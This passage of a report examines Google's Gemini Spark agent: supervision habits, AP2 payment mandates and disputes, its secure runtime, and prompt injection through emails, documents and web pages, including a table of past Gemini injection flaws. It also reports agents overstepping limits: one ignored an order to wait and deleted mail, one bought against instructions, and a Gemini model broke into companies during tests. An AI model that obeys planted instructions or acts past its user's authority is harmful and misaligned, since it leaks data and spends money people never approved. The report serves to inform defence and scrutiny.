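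According to Yue, the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the conversation no longer fit in the model's working memory. The agent then compressed the earlier part into a summary, a step known as compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. This explanation is Yue's own, but it is plausible because agents that work for a long time commonly use compaction.

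The rule about asking first could get lost because it was only a sentence in the conversation, and the order to stop was only another message for the model to process. Spark should handle both better. Google has built confirmations into the product, so users don't have to request them, and Spark has a "Stop" button separate from the messages in the thread. If ordinary software acts on that button, the task will end even if the model has lost earlier instructions.

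Part of the risk remains. Users may add their own rules in a thread, such as "don't archive anything from my accountant", but Google's help page does not explain how Spark preserves these during a long task. Google warns that Spark can make bulk changes to private reminders without a confirmation, so a user's own instruction may sometimes be the only safeguard against a mass deletion. Yue could also reach the machine, whereas Spark runs in Google's data centres, so its user depends on the button and an internet connection.

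Yue's agent worked well on a test inbox for weeks, which gave her good reason to trust it with small jobs. She then gave it a larger job, and it failed in a way the small ones could not have revealed. Spark's users could easily do the same, starting with a weekly summary of newsletters and later letting Spark manage a whole mailbox.

### How people supervise agents in practice

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, analysed how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

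Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, which suggests that they weren't simply growing careless. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.) Anthropic's interpretation is that as people learn, they stop checking every step in advance, let the agent work, and step in when something looks wrong. The data fits that interpretation, although people who go on to use an agent hundreds of times may have differed from the rest at the start.

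On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Spark can also ask questions while it works, and an agent that asks when it is unsure needs less supervision. Asking does not help with mistakes the agent makes confidently, such as Spark's invented sign-up sheet.

Spark's users may also come to trust the agent more and manually approve fewer of its actions, but it will be harder for them to interrupt it when something looks wrong. Programmers can interrupt because they often have the agent's work in front of them. Spark's selling point is that users don't have to watch it work, and a person who is asleep when a scheduled task runs can't notice a problem. If users relax their approvals as the programmers did, they may have nothing to replace them with.

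Spark's users are also becoming less experienced on average, now that Google has opened the agent to non-paying users. If the newcomers behave like the beginners Anthropic studied, they will interrupt the agent less often than experienced users do, when they know least about how it fails.

In Gemini Enterprise, a Google product for businesses, scheduled chat agents work with the user's credentials, which expire every 14 days, according to Google Cloud's *Schedule chat agent executions*. The schedules stop unless the user returns to refresh the credentials by hand. Google mentions no such limit on its help page for Spark. A similar rule in Spark would be a nuisance for someone who relies on a daily digest, and people might click "refresh" without reviewing anything. However, it would stop schedules that their owners have forgotten, which advice about active supervision cannot do.

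## Letting an agent spend money

Spark can now buy things as well as prepare purchases. Google promised in May that Spark would shop through the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) within months, according to Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you*. AP2 is a technical standard that Google introduced for recording and checking what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Google's change log for Spark had no entry for AP2 up to 17 July. AP2 arrived with the 17 November update.

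### Three routes to a purchase

| Route | Start | Where | How the payment happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's website, through Chrome | 30 July | United States at launch | Spark pauses; the user confirms and may have to enter the card details |
| A connected app, such as Instacart | 1 July | No separate country list | Spark should ask before any purchase |
| AP2, with a card in Google Pay | 17 November | United States first | Spark pays after the user confirms |

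The Chrome route works with the most shops, because they need no special software for it. The connected-app route is the least clear, since Google's change log records when Instacart became available in Spark but not whether Spark can pay for the groceries or only fill the basket.

Google works with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on AP2 purchases, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). Spark pays with a token that stands in for the card number. Users keep their card's points and purchase protections, and the receipts go to Google Wallet. In Google's example, Gemini compared USB-C chargers, asked which wattage and colour the user wanted, found a $10 discount code and checked out through Google Pay.

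Users in the other five countries where Tasks is free may not be able to pay through it yet. Rijo lists payments among the features that start in the United States, but notes that Google does not say where payments specifically are available. In a subheading, Google promises that Gemini can "pay the bills", but in the example that Newsroom America describes, Gemini only worked out why an electricity bill had reached $389.

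Some of Google's other shopping features are easy to confuse with Spark. Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* introduced a button that buys a tracked item once its price falls within the user's budget and the user confirms. Quintet's *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (2026) reported that Canadians can buy from shops such as lululemon inside the Gemini app. Shoppers complete that checkout themselves instead of giving the task to an agent.

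Sellers can also refuse to deal with agents. Steele reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse assistant from shopping on its site and that United Airlines has announced a policy restricting AI agents. Neither example involves Spark directly, but similar rules could prevent it from finishing a purchase its user has approved.

### How an AP2 purchase works

Google launched AP2 with the support of more than 60 firms, including PayPal, Etsy and Coinbase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The first version had separate mandates for the user's intention, the basket and the payment. (A mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised.) The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate and five roles:

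- The shopping agent finds the product, puts the order together and places it.
- The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate.
- The credential provider holds the user's payment details and releases them for approved purchases. A digital wallet could do this.
- The merchant sells the goods.
- The merchant's payment processor takes the payment.

The trusted surface must run without a language model. The agent supplies the contents of the mandate, but the trusted surface displays them, which makes it harder for a hijacked agent to mislead the user.

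| Mandate | What it records | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | That the agent may buy this particular order | The merchant |
| Payment mandate | That the agent may pay for this particular order | The credential provider, the card network where one is involved, and the payment processor |

The merchant signs the order, and both mandates contain a digital fingerprint of it. If anyone changes the price or the goods afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches. The merchant and the payment companies must use ordinary software for their checks, even if they use AI elsewhere.

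When the user is present, they see the order's final contents and price, and approve the order and the payment. AP2 calls the resulting mandates "closed". The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, receives a payment credential, and passes this to the merchant with the checkout mandate. The merchant then checks the order and starts the payment. Finally, the agent gets a receipt for the order and another for the payment.

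When the user is absent, they approve limits in advance instead. The limits go into open mandates, which also contain the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them. Once the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant and the payment companies compare the order with the user's limits.

Spark's purchases resemble the first kind because, as Steele reports, Gemini needs human approval before it gives out payment information. If this works every time, the user sees each order before paying for it. Google has not announced a mode in which Spark buys things while its user is asleep, although AP2 would allow one.

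Two details of the specification weaken the evidence that mandates provide. One company may fill several or all of the roles, and the merchant and payment companies may rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of a signature made with the user's own credential. If a user disputed a purchase by Spark, much of the proof that they had agreed to it could therefore come from Google, which provides the agent.

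### A mandate for running shoes

Suppose a runner wants an agent to buy running shoes for up to $60 from one named shop by the end of Friday. The agent drafts the open mandates on Monday, and the runner reads and signs them. A mandate can limit the merchants and the items on the order, as Eco explains in its guide to AP2. The runner's mandates limit the price, shop, type of product and date, but the runner did not think to include a size.

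| What the agent tries to buy | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A $54 pair from the named shop on Wednesday | Accepted | It meets every limit |
| The same pair from another shop | Rejected | The mandate names a different shop |
| The same pair on Saturday | Rejected | The mandate has expired |
| Two $40 pairs in one order | Rejected | The total is $80 |
| Two $40 pairs in separate orders | The first is accepted; the second should not happen | An open mandate is good for one accepted purchase |
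| A $54 pair in the wrong size | Accepted | The mandate has no size |

The separate $40 orders are the hardest to stop because each is below $60. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one, so it should stop after a successful purchase. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the specification elsewhere treats the agent as "a potential attacker". If the agent broke the rule, the second order would fail only if the shop or the credential provider tracked used mandates and refused to accept one twice.

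The purchase from another shop raises a similar problem, because the merchant checks the checkout mandate and a dishonest one could skip that check to make a sale. The runner would be safer if the payment mandate also named the shop, since the credential provider could then refuse to release the payment details.

The shoes in the wrong size pass every check because the signatures are valid, the price is correct and the shop sent what the agent ordered. If the runner complains, the mandates will show that the agent had permission to buy those shoes, but not that the runner wanted them or that they were a good buy at $54.

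Adding a size would fix this example but not the general problem, because people's instructions leave out much of what they want. The runner may also want trail shoes, dislike orange and expect the agent to wait for Thursday's sale. Under AP2, the agent turns the request into a mandate, but the specification does not cover how. If the agent misunderstands the request, the mandate will contain the mistake, and the runner has to notice it before signing.

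### Spending limits and the teenager's debit card

Google promised that users would be able to set spending limits and choose preferred merchants. The spending limit is now available, and Newsroom America describes it as a "hard spending cap" that users can set upfront. Neither Newsroom America nor Steele mentions a list of preferred merchants.

Josh Woodward, the Google vice president responsible for the Gemini app, has compared Spark's spending to a teenager's first debit card, according to Wired. The comparison fits the cap. A parent who puts $60 on the card doesn't need to trust the teenager's judgement about every purchase, because the teenager can lose at most $60, and the bank enforces that limit even if the teenager forgets it.

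How well Spark's spending cap works depends on what it covers. A limit of $60 per purchase would allow both $40 orders and any number of others like them. A limit of $60 per task would stop the second order, but a task that runs every week could still spend up to $3,120 in a year. Only a limit on total spending would cap the overall amount, as the balance on a debit card does. Google has not made clear which kind of limit it offers, or whether the cap also applies when Spark shops through Chrome with a card saved on a shop's website.

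The comparison is weaker in other respects. Spark uses the adult's own cards, not a separate one like the teenager's, and can also read the adult's mail. A teenager shops occasionally and learns from a bad purchase, but an agent can repeat an error many times before anyone sees the first receipt. It is also harder to predict what will sway an AI model than what will tempt a teenager, which a parent generally knows.

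### How shopping agents choose

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had AI models choose products from a mock online marketplace. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, reviews and labels to measure how much each feature affected the choice. All the models favoured products in the top row, but they preferred different columns. The models were less likely to choose a product marked as sponsored and more likely to choose one that the marketplace endorsed.

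The models also favored lower prices and higher ratings, as one would expect people to, but some did so far more strongly than others. Two users who give the same instruction to different agents could therefore get different shoes. When a seller's AI rewrote product descriptions to appeal to the buying agents, small changes could win the seller a substantially larger share of sales. These descriptions can be true, so a filter for malicious instructions might not catch them.

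Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research built a larger simulation for *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), with 100 agents acting for customers and 300 for businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. Some tests had businesses try to manipulate these agents, for example with fake credentials or planted instructions (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attempts, but planted instructions made GPT-4o send payments to the dishonest business.

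Both studies used simulated markets and models from 2025, and neither tested Spark. Newer models may choose better, and the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o suggests that resistance to manipulation depends heavily on the model. The results are still relevant to mandates, because an agent could make any of these poor choices without violating its mandate. The runner's agent could buy the first acceptable pair at $59, ignore a better pair at $45, and still be within its $60 limit.

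Mandates narrow the opportunities for manipulation. By naming one shop, the runner keeps the agent away from other sellers, though it may still encounter persuasive descriptions within that shop. AP2 also requires the agent to reveal only the limits that a company needs for its check. If the $60 limit is in the payment mandate, the shop doesn't need to see it, so it has less opportunity to raise its price to match. This protection fails if the agent mentions the limit while asking the shop about shoes.

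### What mandates settle in a dispute

The payment industry presents AP2 as a safeguard against runaway agents. Google Cloud gives the example of an agent buying 200 concert tickets, and describes AP2 as a "trust layer" on top of existing payment systems. PayPal argues that without a common standard, it would be unclear which company was accountable for an agent's purchase. The payment processor Worldline tells merchants that a signed mandate gives them "cryptographic certainty" that the agent is authorised to act.

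The claim about the 200 tickets is sound, as long as the user authorised two and the companies carry out their checks. Worldline's claim is narrower than it may seem, because cryptography can show who signed a mandate and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the user understood it.

Mandates protect shops as well as shoppers. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for communication between agents and shops that Google plans to add to Gemini, works with AP2. According to its documentation, the checkout mandate "protects business" and the payment mandate "protects funds". If the agent orders the wrong size, the shop can use the checkout mandate to show that the agent had permission to order it. This is fair to the shop, which did nothing wrong, but it weakens the runner's case.

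Without a mandate, a dispute can be harder to resolve. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

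Luitel traces this to standing permissions. The user may have given the agent access to their shop account weeks earlier, and that permission still lets it check out today. AP2 would stop this purchase if the shop required a mandate, since the user never signed one. But in Chrome, a signed-in account with a saved card may be enough, so a user who relies on AP2 for protection needs to know whether Spark is paying through AP2 or through Chrome.

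Another proposed standard, the Legal Context Protocol, records the terms an agent agrees to and holds back riskier choices until a person approves them. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that a person who asks for a holiday under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice within it, such as a non-refundable fare. The protocol would help with the fare but not with the runner's shoes, where the problem is the product rather than the terms of sale.

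### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification leaves the resolution process to others. In the United States, a shopper's grounds for disputing an agent's purchase depend partly on whether they paid by credit or debit card, a difference panellists discussed at a November conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

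The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects debit-card users against unauthorised transfers but gives them no general right to dispute charges for faulty or undelivered goods through the bank. Card networks and banks often offer more protection than the law requires, so customers may still get their money back.

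Some cases are fairly clear under these rules. If the agent buys the $54 shoes as instructed, the runner has authorised the charge and owes the money. If the shop never sends them, a runner who paid by credit card can dispute the charge. If the agent orders the wrong size, the shop has delivered what it agreed to, and the runner has to rely on its returns policy.

The difficult case is an agent that goes beyond its instructions, such as one that buys the shoes from a different shop. The official commentary on the debit-card rules covers a similar case between people. If a consumer gives a relative or colleague a card and permission to use it, and that person spends more than they should, the consumer is liable until he or she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transactions. Woodward's comparison is therefore less reassuring in law, because a parent who hands a teenager a debit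 card normally pays for whatever the teenager buys with it.

It is unclear whether the same rule applies to Spark. The law refers to a "person" who receives the card, and Spark is software that Google runs. A bank could argue that the user gave Google access and must bear the consequences. The user could reply that they authorised only one purchase from one shop, and that a mandate shared with the payment companies stated this limit. The owner of an ordinary debit card would have a weaker argument, because a bank normally cannot know what a parent told a teenager.

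Google already tells users of Chrome's auto browse feature that they are responsible for unexpected purchases, but a New York enforcement attorney on the conference panel said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. There is a good case for this, because Google can improve the agent, while a user can only watch it, and Google could spread the cost over many purchases. If one purchase in 10,000 went wrong and cost $50 on average, refunds would cost half a cent per purchase.

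The case for making Google refund a purchase is weaker when the agent follows a careless instruction. If Google had to refund every pair of shoes bought in the wrong size because the user forgot to specify one, users would have less reason to read the mandates they sign. A fair rule might make the provider pay if the agent breaks a limit in the mandate, and the user pay otherwise. Mandates would make that rule workable, but users would then pay for most misunderstandings, even when the agent had drafted the mandate badly.

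Congress has begun to consider how to document agents' actions and authority, but not yet who should bear the losses. According to Fortune, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. It would generally require agents that act for a user under limited and revocable authority to keep real-time records of their actions, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. Luitel objects that the bill does not expressly require records that connect the user's request to the final charge across all the companies involved. Even if an agent's provider kept complete records under the bill, the bank deciding on a refund might be unable to match them to the payment.

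## What the secure runtime isolates

Spark opens files, runs code and browses the web on computers that Google also uses for many other people, so Google has to keep each person's data separate. It also has to stop anything harmful that Spark picks up in one task from affecting the next.

Thomas Kurian (2026), in *Everything Google Cloud customers need to know coming out of Google I/O*, introduced the phrase "secure runtime" on 19 May, the day Google announced Spark. Kurian is the chief executive of Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses, and was writing for its customers. He made three promises about how Spark would run in Gemini Enterprise:

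- Every task runs in a fresh, strictly isolated, ephemeral VM.
- All traffic goes through an "Agent Gateway", which applies data-loss-prevention (DLP) rules. These are automatic checks for sensitive data leaving an organisation.
- The user's credentials stay encrypted, and the agent never sees them directly.

### A new machine for every task

Software called a hypervisor gives each VM on a shared machine its own memory and disk, and stops programs in one VM from reading the contents of another. If one customer's task runs faulty or malicious code, this isolation should keep the code away from other customers' data and from the host, the physical machine that the VMs run on.

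A fresh VM also starts without files from earlier tasks, and Google discards an ephemeral VM after use. For example, Spark might download a tool that converts a supplier's price list but also secretly sends every file it finds to a stranger. The tool may already have sent the price list by the time the task ends, but it is then deleted with the VM, so it can't steal files from later tasks as it could on a lasting machine.

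Kurian writes, a little cautiously, that this design will "help ensure" that data never overlaps between sessions. Researchers occasionally find flaws in hypervisors that let code escape from a VM.

Some information also has to be kept outside the VM because, according to Kurian, Spark learns a user's preferences the more they use it. The documents Spark edits in Drive remain too. A new VM would therefore not remove a harmful instruction from a shared document, and Spark could read it again in a later task.

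### Checking what leaves

Google Cloud compares Agent Gateway to air traffic control for agents and the data they use. A gateway of this kind can check where data is going and what it contains. DLP rules check the contents to guard against leaks, whether the agent has made a mistake or an attacker has misled it.

A typical DLP rule looks for data with a recognisable form. Many payment cards, for example, have 16-digit numbers whose last digit must fit a formula based on the other 15. Only one in ten random 16-digit numbers fits, so checking the formula removes about 90% of the false alarms from a search for any 16 digits. If the software finds a match, it can block the message, hide the number or alert someone.

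DLP works less well when text is sensitive because of its meaning. The flat-hunter's $2,400 rent limit would probably get through, because it looks like any other sum of money. The phrase "we could settle for less" would probably get through too, unless someone had written a rule for it. Kurian does not specify which rules the gateway applies to Spark, or how far customers can write their own.

Google Cloud also has a product called Model Armor, which it says protects against prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. Kurian does not mention Model Armor when he describes Spark.

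### Credentials the agent never sees

Credentials include passwords and the digital tokens that software uses in their place to open an account. Kurian does not explain how Spark uses an account without seeing its credentials, but a common design puts a separate program, or broker, between the agent and the service:

1. The agent asks for the latest emails from a supplier.
2. The broker, which runs outside the agent's VM, adds the user's token and passes the request to Gmail.
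3. Gmail returns the emails, and the agent receives them without the token.

This addresses token theft. An attacker who tricked the agent into revealing everything in its context would not get a token, which could otherwise be used to read the mailbox from another computer for weeks.

Even if the runtime kept an attacker from copying the account's credentials, the attacker could still misuse the account through the agent while the task was running.

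### An email from a perfectly isolated machine

A more basic limit of isolation is that the agent inside the VM has legitimate access to the user's mail and files, which it needs to do its job.

Suppose a sales manager asks Spark to send a price proposal to "Chris", meaning the buyer at Northgate, one of her customers. Her contacts include another Chris, who works for one of Northgate's competitors. Spark picks the wrong Chris, attaches the proposal and asks her to approve the email. She sees the right attachment and first name, and approves it.

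Every part of the secure runtime could work perfectly here and the competitor would still get the prices. The VM is new, and no other customer's task can touch it. Spark never has access to her Gmail token. The gateway allows the request because Gmail is a permitted service and the proposal contains no card numbers. Gmail sends the email because the request is validly authorised. Google discards the VM a few minutes later.

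A stricter DLP rule might not help much. If the company blocked confidential attachments to outside addresses, it would block the correct email too, because the right Chris also works outside the company. Her best chance of stopping the mistake was to check the full address at the confirmation.

An attacker can use the same route by hiding instructions that mislead the agent into choosing the wrong recipient. The runtime can limit what the attacker reaches outside the task, but the agent already has access to the mailbox as part of the task.

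### What consumers get

Kurian's promises apply to Gemini Enterprise, while Google's help page covers the consumer edition, so the two can differ without contradicting each other. The table compares his post with the August version of the help page.

| | Enterprise edition, in Kurian's post | Consumer edition, on the help page |
|---|---|---|
| Data from earlier tasks | Each task starts in a fresh VM | Google saves browser data, files and code data for later sessions |
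| Data going out | Agent Gateway applies DLP rules | Spark limits browsing to relevant sites and actions; Google does not mention DLP |
| Credentials | Encrypted and never directly exposed to the agent | The remote browser saves sign-in cookies; Spark may ask the user to type passwords into the web page |
| Sending email | Spark "requires explicit approval" | Gemini is "designed to ask" |

On that page, Google makes none of the three runtime promises to consumers. The Next Web's report that Spark runs on dedicated VMs suggests some isolation, but a dedicated VM could be reused across tasks. Google may well protect consumers in ways it has not described. It could, for instance, start a new VM for each consumer task and copy the saved files into it.

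The cookies saved in the remote browser need the most care. A sign-in cookie is a small piece of data that shows a website the user has already logged in, and anyone who steals one can often enter the account without a password.

Google has a practical reason to save them, because Spark could not check a website every morning while the user slept if the site asked for a password each time. When the first consumer subscribers got Spark in May, 9to5Google already listed a remote browser "with automatically saved info".

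Saved code and files carry a different risk. Google warns on the help page that a malicious instruction could make Spark install compromised software that keeps sending out private data. Discarding the machine after each task would remove such software. Google instead tells consumers they can protect themselves by deleting their remote browser data and clearing their code execution history and files.

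Users can delete saved data in Spark's settings, which have separate buttons for the browser and for the computer that runs code. Google recommends doing this after sensitive sessions. That is easy after a task the user has watched, but someone with a scheduled task would have to remember to do it after every run. Gemini may also delete saved browser data automatically to protect the user's privacy, although Google does not say when.

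Turning Spark off deletes both kinds of remote data at once, but leaves the user's own Chrome data, task threads and any files that Spark created or changed. A user who suspects a problem could turn Spark off to clear the remote machine. Paused tasks resume automatically when Spark is turned back on, so the user should check the schedules first.

None of this isolates the user's own Chrome. A VM in Google's data centre does not block the agent's access to accounts already signed in there, and deleting remote data does not sign the user out of them.

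### What administrators can control

It is unclear how many businesses have the edition Kurian described. He wrote in May that Spark would reach the Gemini Enterprise app "soon" and that a preview for Workspace business customers was also coming. Google's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* (2026) have no entry for Spark from 26 May to 22 October, but they cover production updates, so Google could have run a private preview without listing it.

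Workalizer's *Navigating Gemini Spark with Google Workspace*, a company blog's summary of a user forum thread, reported that Spark required a personal Google account rather than a work or school one. One reply in the thread suggested that administrators could enable Spark for those accounts, but the second-hand report fits the release notes. Most people using Spark in the first five months were probably consumers, and Google had not made Kurian's promises to them.

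Gemini Enterprise has meanwhile gained several controls for agents and the services they connect to:

| Date | What administrators can do |
|---|---|
| 25 June | Allow or block traffic to particular agents and MCP servers through Agent Gateway |
| 29 June (preview) | Limit the assistant to chosen SharePoint sites and OneDrive locations, for both reading and taking actions |
| 7 July | Restrict which outside data sources employees can connect, and which internet domains those connections can reach |
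| 7 August | Let employees use the company's own MCP servers, which Google blocks by default |
| 31 August | Stop apps from showing sensitive material, and stop employees from uploading it |

The SharePoint and OneDrive limits reduce the agent's legitimate access, which isolation leaves intact. An agent confined to the Northgate folder could still email the wrong Chris, but it could not attach another customer's contract. Consumers have less choice because Google treats all of Workspace as a single connected app. They can also add an MCP server just by entering its address, while business users have to wait for an administrator to lift the block.

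Workspace users can use Gemini Enterprise agents by default, according to Google's *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents*. Administrators can also turn off this general access and approve agents one by one, using the list described in Google's *Manage Gemini Enterprise agents for Workspace users*.

A separate setting controls whether Gemini Enterprise can access Workspace data, and administrators can apply it to particular departments or groups. According to Google's *Turn Gemini Enterprise on or off for users*, changes can take up to 24 hours but usually take effect sooner. An administrator who needs to stop an agent immediately may therefore need another method as well.

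Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced more administrator policies for agents in November. On 24 November, *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) presented Agent Gateway as part of a unified set of security controls across Workspace and Google Cloud.

The release notes do not connect any of the controls in the table to Spark. Kurian's post establishes that Spark's traffic goes through Agent Gateway, but not that every other setting applies to Spark. An employer has little control over Spark in an employee's personal account. If the employee copies a work document into that account, the consumer rules apply to the copy.

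### Outside scrutiny

On 20 May, the software developer Simon Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection", looked for details of how Spark defends against it. The best information he could find was Kurian's description of the secure runtime in a post for business customers.

Willison expected people to put very sensitive data through Spark and hoped that Google had made the system "bullet-proof". If it had not, he thought Spark was a likely setting for the first "challenger disaster" in agent security. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, after NASA had kept flying shuttles with a known fault because earlier flights had survived it.

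Willison had not tried Spark when he gave this warning. Google has published more since then, including the help page's examples of what an attacker might make Spark do. But his difficulty in finding an answer is understandable, because Kurian's three promises mostly limit the damage from a successful attack, and none of them prevents the model from following a planted instruction.

Google confirmed in 2026 that a Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during security tests, according to The Indian Express's September report, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. A Gemini model can therefore cause harm outside a test when its environment fails to contain it, but the incident is not evidence that Spark has done anything similar or that a task could escape Spark's VM.

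Google has outside certifications for related products. For Gemini in Workspace, it lists SOC 1, 2 and 3, ISO 42001, FedRAMP High and HIPAA, among others. SOC reports come from independent auditors who examine a company's controls. ISO 42001 is a standard for managing AI systems, FedRAMP High is a US government security standard for cloud services, and HIPAA is the US law on the privacy of health records.

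These are useful evidence that Google has security procedures and that outsiders have examined some of them. But Google does not name Spark in that list, and it does not cite an outside audit of the secure runtime in Kurian's post, the August help page or the Gemini Enterprise release notes.

An audit could test Kurian's promises. Testers could leave a marked file in one task and look for it in the next, send fake card numbers through the gateway in various formats, and try to make the agent reveal a token. They could try to reach a second test account from inside the first account's VM. A business with access to Spark could run simple versions of most of these checks itself, using invented data.

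## Malicious instructions hidden in emails, documents and web pages

When a user asks Spark to summarise the morning's mail, its language model receives Google's instructions, the user's request and the emails as one long sequence of text. If an email contains an instruction addressed to AI assistants, nothing in the text reliably marks it as coming from someone other than Google or the user. The model may summarise the instruction with the rest of the email or follow it.

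Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that prompt injection is named after SQL injection. In that older attack on databases, someone types a command into a field meant for data, such as a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately. Language models can't separate the two as dependably, because their usefulness depends on following instructions in ordinary language, and emails are written in ordinary language too.

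Developers can label the user's request and the emails differently and train the model to follow the labels. This makes the model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, but doesn't rule it out. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so an attack that fails once may work on the second try.

Google's help page warns that websites, emails, documents, .md files (a plain-text format) and multimedia may contain malicious instructions that are hidden from the user but visible to the agent. An imported skill could be an especially direct route for such instructions, since Spark is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill.

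Google gives four examples of what a planted instruction could tell the agent to do:

- Take private information from emails or documents and post it on a public website.
- Send the user's Gmail messages to an outside service without the user knowing.
- Expose insights about the user, based on data in connected apps.
- Run a malicious command, or install compromised software that keeps sending data out.

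### Three conditions for data theft

All four examples can involve private data leaving the user's control. Willison argues that this kind of theft is possible when an agent has access to private data, is exposed to content that an attacker can influence, and can send information out. An agent that lacks any one of these three conditions may still misbehave, but an attacker can't use it to steal private data this way.

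Spark meets the first condition as soon as the user connects Workspace, and the local browser extends its access to every site where the user is signed in. It meets the second because anyone who knows the user's address can send them an email or calendar invitation. Shared documents, comments and web pages also contain text written by other people.

Google has put most of its restrictions on the third condition, Spark's ability to send data out. Spark can send email, fill in web forms and edit shared documents, but it should ask the user before doing so. It can also pass data to connected apps. Browsing is harder to restrict, because even a request to load a page can send information to the site's owner.

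Willison advises users to avoid combining private data, content from strangers and the ability to send messages. This is difficult with Spark because a mailbox has all three. Even if a user turned off browsing and disconnected every outside app, Gmail would still combine them. Much therefore depends on the confirmation before Spark sends a message.

The three conditions also cover only theft. An attacker can do other damage just by getting an agent to read their text, if the agent can make changes. Spark, for instance, can delete files and reminders.

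### Flaws that researchers found in Gemini

Researchers have shown several times that planted instructions could take over Google's AI products. The best-known findings date from 2025, before Spark existed, but they are relevant because Spark reads the same kinds of content through the same Google services.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 attack scenarios against Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones and Google Assistant. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes three flaws, one each in a tool for Google Cloud customers, personalised search and Gemini's browsing tool. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that the security company Noma found a flaw called GeminiJack in Gemini Enterprise and a related search product.

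| Finding | Point of entry | What an attacker could reach | What the user had to do | Google's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Invitation Is All You Need!* | An email, calendar invitation or shared document | Emails, meetings, location, live video and smart-home devices | Ask an ordinary question about mail, events or files | More confirmations, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers |
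| Tenable: Cloud Assist | A log entry that an outsider could create | The user's login details, through a false link in a summary | Ask Gemini about the logs, then fall for the link | No more clickable links in log summaries |
| Tenable: personalised search | The user's search history | Saved personal information and location | Visit a malicious site, use Gemini and click a link | Withdrew the vulnerable model and strengthened the feature |
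| Tenable: browsing tool | Any planted instruction that Gemini read | Saved personal information and location | Nothing more once Gemini had read the instruction | Blocked this way of sending data out |
| GeminiJack | An email, calendar invitation or shared document | A company's emails, calendars and documents | Run a routine search | In place by November 2025; details not public |

Most of the attacks in *Invitation Is All You Need!* required only a laptop and the victim's email address. The victim then had to do something ordinary, such as asking Gemini about the day's meetings. In demonstrations on their own accounts, Nassi and colleagues opened windows in an apartment, turned on a boiler and started a Zoom video stream. They rated ten of the 14 scenarios as high risk or worse.

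Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025. In a statement for the paper, Google thanked them and said it had deployed several layers of defence, but called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. The researchers estimated that a good set of defences would lower every risk to medium or below. They based this on their own judgement of how hard the attacks would become and did not test it by attacking the improved product.

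Noma called GeminiJack a "zero-click" flaw because the victim did not have to open the attacker's message or follow a link. The attack began when an employee's search brought up the planted text. Noma reported the flaw in June 2025, and Google took until November to resolve it. A Noma researcher told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details of its fix, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it would stop a variation of the attack.

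Google has closed particular routes of attack as they were reported, but the model still has difficulty telling instructions from content. In January 2026, seven months after Google's statement to Nassi and colleagues, SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported another flaw, this one exploited through a calendar invitation. The security company Miggo had found that it could expose private meeting details, and Google had since mitigated it. SafeBreach's finding about messaging notifications, reported by Fadilpašić, followed in June.

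Spark also removes one of the obstacles to these attacks. In most of the 2025 cases, nothing happened until a person asked Gemini a question. Spark can run a prompt automatically, either on a schedule, such as every Monday at 9 a.m., or whenever a certain event occurs. Nassi and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI systems that process incoming messages automatically would pose this danger.

#### Attacks outside the laboratory

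Public reporting up to early December 2026 does not appear to describe any prompt injection flaw in Spark itself or any real attack on its users. This is mildly reassuring after six months of use, but researchers often keep a flaw private until the company has fixed it, and victims might not notice a successful attack.

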